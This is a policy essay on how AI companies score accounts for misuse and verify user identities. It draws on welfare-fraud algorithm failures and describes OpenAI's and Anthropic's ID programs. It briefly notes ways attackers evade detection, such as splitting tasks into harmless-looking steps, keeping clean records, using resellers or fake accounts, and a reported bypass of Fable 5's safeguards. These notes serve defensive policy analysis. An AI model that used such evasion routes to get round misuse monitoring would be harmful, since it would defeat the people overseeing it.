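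Michigan's worst failure was letting a flag lead automatically to a fraud decision. The same software would have done far less damage if a mismatch had led only to a phone call about someone's wages. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

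### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Netherlands, officials rather than software decided whether to cut someone's benefits. Tax authorities still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

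From 2013 to 2019, a risk model in the Netherlands scored applications for childcare and rent benefits every month and sent those with the highest scores to staff. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International examined the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) and concluded that people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

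Removing nationality from the model would not have solved the whole problem. According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the risk model would select someone in 2014 were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others. A much simpler rule, which selected families with large allowances, had an odds ratio of 5.60, even though allowance size is not a direct measure of nationality. The ratio for cases that came through a fraud team known as CAF was 16.10, higher than the model's.

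The best evidence on what happened after selection comes from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of them. The study did not check whether those decisions were right, so this rate does not establish that the model was precise. The agency applied the law very strictly until the end of 2019, and the model was originally meant to find errors, not fraud.

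The agency compared 1,200 of these cases with 1,200 chosen in other ways and found no sign that staff treated people more harshly after the model selected them. The comparison group for rent benefits proved unsuitable, so the result is more convincing for childcare benefits. Excluding people the agency had sampled because they were known victims, 146 of 500 childcare applicants selected by the model were later recognized as victims of the scandal, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group.

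These results suggest that the model's main fault was whom it selected, while much of the damage came from how officials treated anyone under suspicion. Dutch law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. In the childcare sample, 221 people whom the model had selected did not fully answer a request for information, and staff reminded only 71 of them. Officials also labeled about 12 percent of the childcare selections as involving intent or gross negligence, which could prevent a parent from paying the debt in installments. Sometimes they applied this label just because a parent owed more than a certain amount.

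Staff could also mark a person for special treatment, which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did this in 39 percent of the childcare cases that the model had selected and 31 percent of the others. The marks seldom led to new demands for evidence, but they show how a person who is suspected early can be checked again because of it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

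Amsterdam knew about the national scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the three organizations unusual access.

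Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. They consulted Deloitte, data protection officials and a council that represented welfare recipients. The council persuaded the designers to remove some variables but still opposed the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

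Employees, rather than the flag itself, would decide each claim. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether an investigation was justified, another would carry it out and a third would make the decision. A mistaken flag could still be unpleasant for the applicant, because investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

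The city first ran the model on past applications, where its flags could not affect anyone. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers then changed how much different past cases counted in training, and most of this gap disappeared. They had used one of several conflicting definitions of fairness.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The correction had also widened an existing gap between parents and people without children that the city had not checked for.

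Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model's true rate of wrongful flags was about 17 percent for both. One group's measured rate would still be at least 22 percent higher than the other's about one time in 13. The pilot was too small for the city to tell whether the model was fair, so it couldn't assure applicants that it was.

Smart Check also flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports attributes to a threshold set too low, at a score of 0.56. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance that a case deserved investigation in training data where half did, Bayes' rule would put the chance at only about 9 percent in a population where 7 percent did.

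Raising the threshold would have been easy but might not have fixed the shifting bias. Amsterdam designed the human checks and the consequences much better than Michigan did, so the failure lay mainly in the model and its threshold. The city ended the project in November 2023 after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether scoring beats the alternatives

Smart Check looks less bad beside the caseworkers it would have replaced. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, and in tests before the pilot the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that dropping the model meant going back to a process with its own biases. But the model lost its advantage in accuracy in the more important test, when the city used it on new applicants.

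Scoring probably does much better than choosing people at random. In the BBVA test, about 2.3 percent of payments were fraudulent. Payments flagged by the bank's existing system were fraudulent about five times as often, and those flagged by the best model about 18 times as often. In Amsterdam, somewhat fewer than half of investigations found a problem, and Smart Check was roughly as good as caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. If only a few percent of all applications are fraudulent, both Smart Check and the caseworkers probably do better than random selection, though investigators also count honest mistakes as problems.

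Dutch officials still disagree about whether scoring people is justified. Dienst Toeslagen argues that it cannot check every application by hand and must select some, and in 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefits. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination urged the government in May 2026 to stop this kind of profiling. One of the commission's members acknowledged in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that agencies see profiling as a way to catch many offenders with limited staff. The commission judged the practice by the rule of law and democratic legitimacy as well as by its results, so a more accurate model would not fully answer its objection.

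The same objection is weaker against an AI company, because users can often switch to a competitor, while parents can't choose another tax authority. It becomes stronger if people need frontier models for their work and the main companies all score them similarly.

### Applying this to AI accounts

An AI company that trains a detector on its past bans has the same problem as Amsterdam, because accounts that drew an investigator's attention are not typical. It could instead run a new detector on a random sample of all accounts before using it to restrict anyone. In the earlier example, where 1 account in 10,000 is misused, a sample of 100,000 accounts would produce about 1,000 false flags. Reviewers could learn a lot from these about which honest users the detector mistakes for attackers. The sample would contain only about 10 misused accounts, too few to measure recall well, so the company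 would still need tests built from known attacks.

Michigan's experience is a strong reason not to let a score alone trigger a ban. A reviewer needs evidence beyond the flag and must be as free to reject the flag as to confirm it. A company should also be careful about treating silence as a sign of guilt, because someone who ignores a request for identification may have stopped using the account, as Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits. Banks can often resolve a flag by asking the cardholder, but an AI company gains less from asking, because an attacker who owns the account will lie.

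Corrections need testing on live traffic across all groups, including those they weren't meant to help. If a company retrains its detector to stop flagging penetration testers, it should check whether false flags have risen among students or biologists. A small pilot may not reveal such an increase, particularly in occupations with few users.

Records of suspicion should also expire. Dienst Toeslagen eventually deleted every special-treatment mark more than a year old and tightened the rules for adding new ones. An AI company could similarly let strikes expire, though a patient attacker might then wait for a clean record. It could reduce that risk by keeping confirmed attacks on file longer than unverified flags.

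## Proposals to verify the identity of frontier model users

When an AI company bans an attacker, it often bans only an email address, so the attacker can return with another. An identity check ties an account to a real person, which makes a ban harder to escape and gives investigators a name to start from. It reveals much less about what the person intends, and it has no effect on models that people can download and run themselves.

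### The four parts of know-your-customer

Banks use the term know-your-customer (KYC) for four tasks. When the baker from the earlier example opens an account, the bank identifies the baker by checking a name, address and date of birth against a document. It does due diligence by asking what the business sells and how much cash it handles. If the baker seems risky, the bank does enhanced due diligence, perhaps by asking for tax returns or looking into the other owners. It then monitors the account for as long as the baker remains a customer.

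AI companies have mostly started by monitoring and scoring the conduct of users whom they may know only by an email address and a payment card, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A bank expects cash deposits from a customer it knows runs a bakery, but OpenAI may not know that a new user with a suspicious script has just taken a job in security.

| Part of KYC | What a bank does | Closest equivalent at an AI company |
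|---|---|---|
| Identification | Checks a name and address against a document | A passport or driver's license and a selfie |
| Due diligence | Asks about the business and its usual payments | Questions about the intended use in an application for trusted access |
| Enhanced due diligence | Asks riskier customers for more evidence | Separate approval for the most capable cybersecurity models |
| Continuing monitoring | Reviews unusual transactions | Behavioral risk scoring |

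Some proposals borrow only the identity check from know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that companies can apply while a model is in use, distinguishes full regulatory KYC from "authenticated account identity". Under this lighter standard, a provider verifies who each API customer is, keeps logs that link requests to customers, and lets regulators or auditors see the logs. The provider can then trace a harmful request to a customer, but it doesn't have to ask customers in advance what they plan to do.

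### Checks on companies that rent computing power

Early proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI concerned companies that rent out computing power, not companies that run chatbots. In 2023, AI governance researchers proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model. A cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas a company that exports a chip has little control over who uses it afterward.

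Under the 2023 scheme, the government would work with industry to set a computing power threshold that exempted ordinary customers, and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, since a customer refused in one country could otherwise rent computing power in another.

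A threshold of this kind affects very few people. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to reach that total, so a developer would need about 10,000 such chips for nine or ten months. A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work among several providers, so the providers might have to compare records.

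*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version. Customers above the threshold would declare the purpose of their projects, providers would log their use, and automated checks would compare their names with international watchlists. The proposal describes KYC as a way to verify both identity and intent, but customers could misstate their purpose. A provider might learn from the logs that a customer who had declared a weather model was training a chatbot, but not how the customer would later use the chatbot.

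The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers on January 29, 2024. In its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a defense against foreign hackers. Cloud providers would have to track all their customers' identities and verify those of foreign customers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. They would also have to ensure that foreign resellers identified their customers, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Although the rule was mainly about foreigners, a provider can't tell who is foreign without collecting some information from everyone.

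The department took comments until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

The government also restricted rented computing power through a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced computing equipment in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Data center operators will presumably have to trace who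 owns their customers.

None of these measures would identify someone who types a harmful request into ChatGPT. They would also miss most people who rent a few chips to run a downloaded model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

### From organization verification to Daybreak

OpenAI began checking the identity of some API customers in April 2025. Its organization verification process required someone from a business to show a government ID before the business could use certain advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name.

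Trusted Access for Cyber, which followed in February 2026, also took the user's purpose into account. It offered security professionals fewer refusals and an invitation-only program for those who needed more capable or permissive models. OpenAI expected many other models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download, to become good at cybersecurity soon, and it wanted defenders to benefit from its own models first.

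The program is now called Daybreak. Ordinary users have standard access, and approved users can get one of two further tiers. OpenAI describes the tiers as follows:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user | Approved individuals and organizations | Approved organizations |
| Main uses | Secure coding, threat modeling and patching | Malware analysis, incident response and sorting vulnerabilities by urgency | Advanced authorized security tests and controlled vulnerability research |
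| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialized cyber models | No access | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

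The newcomer with the suspicious script could apply for Blue, which covers malware analysis. Before the identity check can begin, an individual applicant needs an eligible paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and at least one physical security key. The check goes through Persona, which also handles OpenAI's age checks, and includes a government ID and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI then considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly.

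The ID links the account to a person when they apply. The security key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who tricks the user out of a password still can't get in. This protection matters because a vetted account is more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one. Existing individual members had until October 1, 2026 to add a key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who no longer has one.

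A key does not prevent its owner from misusing the account or lending it to someone else. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak access or use it to serve their own customers, and it keeps some safeguards active after approving them. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from internet addresses it has approved, so an approved employee who wanted to share access would have to route the requests through the employer's network.

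Daybreak also shows that OpenAI requires more than a verified name for its most sensitive capabilities. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance researcher with a passport, a security key and Blue approval normally gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as an ordinary user. OpenAI's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra with Blue switched on doesn't describe what most individual members get today, though OpenAI has been working to reduce that model's refusals for Blue members.

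Requiring users to belong to an organization gives OpenAI another party to hold responsible and an administrator who can remove a user. It also favors people with an employer, even though a freelance penetration tester may do the same work as a security company's staff, with just as much permission from the client.

In 2025, OpenAI created a similar program for biology, the Life Science Research Special Access Program. It offers vetted customers a less restricted model for biodefense and other life science research, while still blocking help with weapons. Vetting may be easier in biology, because a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens is usually already overseen by a biosafety committee. Security researchers often have no comparable body to vouch for them.

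### When Anthropic asks for identification

Anthropic announced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026, also through Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety or compliance measures. The user has to show an original government-issued photo ID, not a scan or digital ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic estimates that the process usually takes less than five minutes.

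The first occasion depends on what the user wants to do, but the other two could apply to almost anyone. Anthropic can still ban an account that has passed the check if the user violates its policies.

Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, allows the company to ask for an identity document, a selfie and a template of the user's face in some circumstances. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), company spokesperson Michael Aciman said this applied to a small number of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal instead of being suspended outright.

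Identity verification is a good solution for an adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor, because a passport shows the person's age. It is much less useful to a penetration tester whom Anthropic wrongly suspects of hacking. The tester can prove who they are, but the reviewer needs to know whether a client authorized the test. A contract or a call to the client would be better evidence than a passport, and the tester might not have to take a face scan.

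Anthropic says it checks identities to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Didit, a company that sells identity checks, offers a more specific explanation in *KYC in the LLM Era*. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train cheaper models on Claude's answers. Identity checks followed two months later, and Didit believes the two events are connected. This is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it, and Anthropic also needed a way to keep minors off Claude.

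### How a score decides who must show identification

Step-up verification combines risk scoring with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The company uses its estimate of each user's risk to decide who must provide an identity document. OpenAI did this with heavy dual-use users of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic does it with some of the users it has flagged.

Some companies use a cruder signal, the volume of output a user needs. A safety framework from the chipmaker Nvidia, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes know-your-customer (KYC) screening "for users with high output needs". High volume could indicate an attack or an attempt to copy a model, but a hospital summarizing thousands of patient records would also exceed a volume limit.

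Any errors in the score carry over to the identity checks. In the hypothetical population of 10 million accounts, a company that checked everyone the detector flagged would ask 99,990 honest people and 900 misusers for identification.

The company would then have to decide what to do about people who refuse. If 10 percent of the honest users and 60 percent of the misusers don't complete the check, that group contains 9,999 honest people and 540 misusers, so only about 5 percent of it is misusing the model. Many of the others may dislike giving a company a face scan, and some may have no acceptable document. Failing to complete the check is evidence of misuse, but the 5 percent rate in this example is below the 9 percent that would justify a ban that costs $2,000 to prevent $20,000 in harm.

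Completing the check is not strong evidence of innocence either. Of the people who complete it, 360 are misusers and about 90,000 are honest, so the chance that any one of them is misusing the model is about 0.4 percent, down from 0.9 percent before the check. The reduction is useful, but it comes entirely from misusers who gave up, because the document does not show what a person plans to do.

### The Fable directive and the question of nationality

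A June 2026 US government directive showed how identity checks could become necessary even for users whom nobody suspects. It barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

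The directive did not order Anthropic to verify its users' identities, but the company could have kept serving Americans if it had known every user's citizenship. A company that expects more such orders therefore has a reason to collect nationality in advance, even though nationality is weak evidence of whether a particular user is dangerous.

The identity checks Anthropic had already announced would not have been enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* pointed out that driver's licenses in most US states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, denied that the new privacy policy had anything to do with the two models.

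Checking nationality is even harder when a business comes between the AI company and the user. A software company might call Claude from an internal tool used by staff in five countries, or from an automated agent that nobody logs in to. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that such indirect use could count as an export and advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models. An order addressed to one AI company could lead thousands of employers to check their own workers' nationalities.

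The government began to relax the order by approving organizations, not individuals. In a June 26 letter, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to entities named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models, sharing information about misuse, doing joint research and working toward a common industry standard. It did not commit to checking users' identities.

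### Bills in Congress

The proposals in Congress that come closest to universal identity checks concern children rather than dangerous capabilities. The GUARD Act would require age verification for users of AI chatbots, including any system that responds to open-ended questions, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 around the start of May 2026. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes a proposal to freeze existing accounts until their owners provide verifiable evidence of age. A company could not rely on a stated birth date, but it could use a reliable method other than a government ID.

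These bills would burden nearly every user but do little against cyberattacks or biological weapons. A test that only estimates whether someone is over 18 would not give the company the person's name, so a banned attacker could return and pass it again. But if companies chose to check passports, they would have most of what they need for universal KYC.

The FRONTIER Act deals with catastrophic risk more directly. It would require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft and respond to serious incidents. The bill's list of what a framework must cover does not include verifying users' identities, though a developer could choose identity checks as one of its safeguards.

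### What a verified name adds

Someone who has shown a passport risks arrest as well as the loss of their account if they misuse a model, because the company can give their name to the police. This should deter a fraudster who lives under the same legal system as the AI company. It should do much less to deter an intelligence agency or a gang in an uncooperative country, whose members have little fear of arrest and can obtain other people's documents.

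Verified identity is most valuable for enforcing bans. The three companies in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which could look like an ordinary subscriber's use. Anthropic might ban hundreds of these accounts without slowing the companies down. If each account had required a different person's ID and live face scan, the companies would have needed 24,000 people or as many successful forgeries. The check would have achieved far less if they could have passed it by reusing a few documents, so the AI provider has to limit how many accounts each person can open.

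A name also helps investigators connect evidence. If two accounts that each asked for part of an attack belong to the same person, the company can review them together. The company may miss the connection if the attacker uses a friend's ID for the second account or does the rest of the work with another company's model.

Banks show that identifying customers does little to reduce false alarms. The large US banks in the 2018 survey had to identify their customers, yet they filed only about one report for every 25 alerts. A customer's legal name did not help an analyst judge whether a cash deposit was suspicious, but the bank's due diligence did, by showing that the customer was a baker.

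An AI company that wants fewer false flags should put more effort into verifying users' occupations and authorization than their faces. It could then compare a malware analyst's flags with those of other malware analysts. However, an analyst can still misuse skills learned at work.

The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue members after it found a technical error in its verification process. It acknowledged that the error was its own and asked the affected members to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

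### Open-weight models and resold access

Identity checks also do less good when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. After Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in the incident that led to the June directive, Anthropic tested other models. It found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also demonstrate how to exploit the one vulnerability the researchers had exploited with Fable 5. A passport check on Fable 5 would have done little to stop an attacker from doing that work.

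Anthropic described the tasks as routine defensive work, so the result does not show that open-weight models can match Mythos 5 in a difficult attack. Identity checks can still be worthwhile for help that only a few companies offer. They become less useful as open-weight models catch up, but they continue to burden users unless the companies drop them.

Resellers create another way around the checks by selling access to other companies' models through their own APIs. The developer sees the reseller's account and may know nothing about the person who wrote the prompt. *KBF* (2026) tested whether such services provide the models they advertise, by asking factual questions that a given model answers in a characteristic way. It audited 28 unofficial endpoints, and 7 gave results inconsistent with the advertised model. Most of the 7 were advertised as a premium version of Claude.

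The other 21 endpoints passed the test. The method had caught all 155 substitutions in an earlier trial, so most of these sellers were probably providing the real models. The audit did not measure how many attackers buy access this way, but it gives reason to doubt that a developer's identity check covers everyone who uses its models.

A developer can forbid resale, as OpenAI does for Daybreak, or require resellers to identify their customers, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign resellers of cloud services. It can also look for accounts whose requests seem to come from many unrelated people. That last approach is a form of behavioral scoring, so it may wrongly flag a small business whose employees share a login.

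### Three ways to decide whom to check

A company can verify everyone, only people who want a sensitive capability, or only people its scoring system flags. The invented population allows a rough comparison of these options. Suppose 2 percent of legitimate users and 70 percent of misusers want the sensitive capability. The detector still has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. As before, 10 percent of the legitimate users and 60 percent of the misusers who face an identity check don't complete it, and they lose any access that depended on it.

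| Design | Legitimate users asked | Legitimate users who lose access | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users asked per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9,999,000 | 999,900 | 600 | 16,665 |
| Capability-based | 199,980 | 19,998 | 420 | 476 |
| Score-triggered | 99,990 | 9,999 | 540 | 185 |

Universal KYC stops the most misusers, but only 60 more than score-triggered KYC. To stop those 60, the company has to check another 9.9 million legitimate users, or about 165,000 for each additional misuser. People who don't complete a universal check also lose the whole service, including help with letters and homework, which poses hardly any risk.

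The best argument for universal checks is that they work against large numbers of fake accounts. The companies that copied Claude's answers may not have needed any restricted capability, and each account could have kept a low risk score. Universal checks also apply before anyone has misused the model, and they don't single out security workers as suspects. But a provider could stop some of the fake accounts by checking only customers who open many accounts or share payment details with other accounts.

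Score-triggered KYC looks best in the table because the hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of misusers. A patient attacker who keeps a clean record would never have to show identification. If the detector caught fewer than 70 percent of misusers, score-triggered KYC would stop fewer of them than the capability-based design, and at 50 percent it would stop only 300. The identity check also comes after the suspicious behavior, when the attacker may already have the answer.

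Capability-based KYC doesn't depend on the detector. A newcomer and a long-standing customer who want the same exploit must both show ID, and neither needs to for ordinary work. The 300 misusers who never have to show ID are those who don't want the sensitive capability, so the most dangerous attackers are more likely to be among the 700 who must show it. Users also know in advance which capabilities require ID, so they can decide whether a capability is worth showing ID for.

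The design can fail if a company defines the sensitive capability too broadly. For example, if the definition covered all debugging and half of legitimate users needed it, the company would have to check about 5 million of them. The design can also fail if an attacker splits the work into steps that each seem harmless, because the attacker might never ask for anything on the restricted list.

For severe cyber and biological risks, capability-based checks seem the best starting point, with monitoring to catch vetted users who abuse their access and attackers who work around the restrictions. If monitoring flags an ordinary account, the company could first block the risky capability and require identification only if the user wants that capability back. The company should also retest the restricted capabilities against current open-weight models and end the identity check for any that people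 can easily get elsewhere.

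## Unequal effects on legitimate users

An identity check will be much harder for some honest people to pass than for others, even if it applies to everyone who wants a sensitive capability. Risk scores can also burden some honest users more than others, because ordinary circumstances such as working at night can look like signs of misuse. A company that wants to spread its errors fairly across groups has to choose which measure of error to equalize, because it can't equalize all of them when groups misuse a model at different rates.

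### Three ways to compare groups

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the group they belong to, as a company would if it refused every user from one country. Disparate impact can come from a rule that does not mention the group. Suppose a company restricts accounts that connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. If Iranians use VPNs more than Canadians do, the rule will restrict a larger share of Iranians.

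Statisticians have several ways to check whether a system treats groups equally:

- Equal false positive rates: the system flags the same share of legitimate users in each group.
- Equal precision: the same share of flags is correct in each group.
- Equal flag rates: the system flags the same share of each group, whether or not the flags are correct.

A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, showed that these criteria can conflict. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes a finding by the news organization ProPublica that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended,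 compared with 39 percent of white defendants, and when these base rates differ between groups, some of the measures must differ too.

Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is a group's false positive rate, p is its base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision of the flags on that group. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of misusers the system misses, so 1 − FNR is recall.

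The formula's first term, p/(1 − p), is the number of misusers per legitimate user. Multiplying it by recall gives the number of correct flags per legitimate user. The middle term is the number of false flags per correct flag, so the product of all three terms is the number of false flags per legitimate user.

Suppose an AI company has two groups of users. In group A, 0.2 percent misuse the model, and in group B, 0.1 percent do. The system's precision is 25 percent and its miss rate is 20 percent in both groups. The false positive rate is then 0.002/0.998 × 3 × 0.8, or about 0.48 percent, in group A and about 0.24 percent in group B. An honest user in group A is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, even though the system's precision and miss rate are the same for both groups.

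The company could reduce the burden on group A by raising its threshold for that group, but it would then miss more misusers. The last two rows of this table assume that the detector's recall in group A falls to 60 and 55 percent:

| | Accounts flagged | Precision | False positive rate | Misusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, throughout | 3,200 | 25% | 0.24% | 200 of 1,000 |
| Group A, equal precision | 6,400 | 25% | 0.48% | 400 of 2,000 |
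| Group A, equal false positive rate | 3,600 | 33% | 0.24% | 800 of 2,000 |
| Group A, equal flag rate | 3,200 | 34% | 0.21% | 900 of 2,000 |

Separate thresholds are also a form of disparate treatment, since two people with the same score would get different results because of their group. A better detector would avoid this problem by reducing false flags in group A without missing more misusers.

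Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three fairness conditions for scores that express a probability. A score of 20 percent should mean a 20 percent chance of misuse in every group. The average score of legitimate users should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of misusers. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts everyone's conduct perfectly. The result also applies to human judgment, so a company can't avoid the trade-off by replacing software with reviewers.

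### Choosing a measure

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a criterion, and the right one depends on what the company does with a flag. If restrictions take effect automatically, the false positive rate seems the most important, because it is an honest user's chance of being restricted. Precision matters more to a reviewer deciding how seriously to take each flag. If precision is much lower for one group, the reviewer should demand more evidence before restricting members of that group.

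Equal flag rates are harder to defend as a goal, because they ignore who is misusing the model. Chouldechova sets that criterion aside in crime prediction for a similar reason. But a company can calculate flag rates without knowing which users were honest. In the earlier population of 10 million accounts, more than 99 percent of flags were false, so each group's flag rate would nearly equal its false positive rate. A company that found it was flagging nurses five times as often as teachers would have good reason to investigate.

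The AI provider would still have to know which users were nurses and teachers. It could ask a random sample of users to volunteer their occupation, nationality and first language, and keep the answers from the people who make enforcement decisions.

### Five hard cases

OpenAI and Anthropic give no false positive rates by occupation, working hours or nationality in their descriptions of account scoring. The cases below are therefore inferences from the signals and rules the companies have disclosed, with measurements only where a related test exists.

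OpenAI's age system could mistake a night-shift worker for a teenager because it uses the hours when an account is active as a proxy for age. Comparing people with their own past habits, as banks do, would mostly avoid this problem, but someone who switched to days after two years of night shifts would then look unusual.

For a security student, the likely proxies for risk are a new account and a sudden interest in attacks. The student could explain that the questions are for a course, but this may not help. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested four models on 50 cybersecurity tasks, adding statements that the user was doing a lab assignment, defending a company's systems, testing them for a client or measuring a model's abilities. These statements barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but had more effect on the other two models. Ignoring the statements makes sense when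 an attacker can type the same words, but it leaves an honest student with no easy way to be believed. The test measured responses to single requests, so it does not show how a new account affects the student's access.

OpenAI rejects individual applications to Daybreak if the identity check shows that the applicant is under 18, which leaves a 17-year-old student with fewer options. Because the age rule is explicit, its effect is certain for anyone it covers, but OpenAI does not report how many students it turns away.

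A journalist might use a VPN to protect a source, but a company may see only an internet address shared by many strangers, some of whom may be returning after a ban or connecting from a country the company does not serve. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how Claude users in China exchange advice about which internet addresses, time zones and languages keep an account safe. This advice shows that users believe these signals matter, but it does not measure how much they matter, and users can easily mistake coincidence for a rule.

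Identity checks use a government document as a sign of trustworthiness, which makes them difficult for refugees. A refugee may have left a passport behind, or may hold only a temporary paper that the verification company does not recognize. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes failure rates by type of document.

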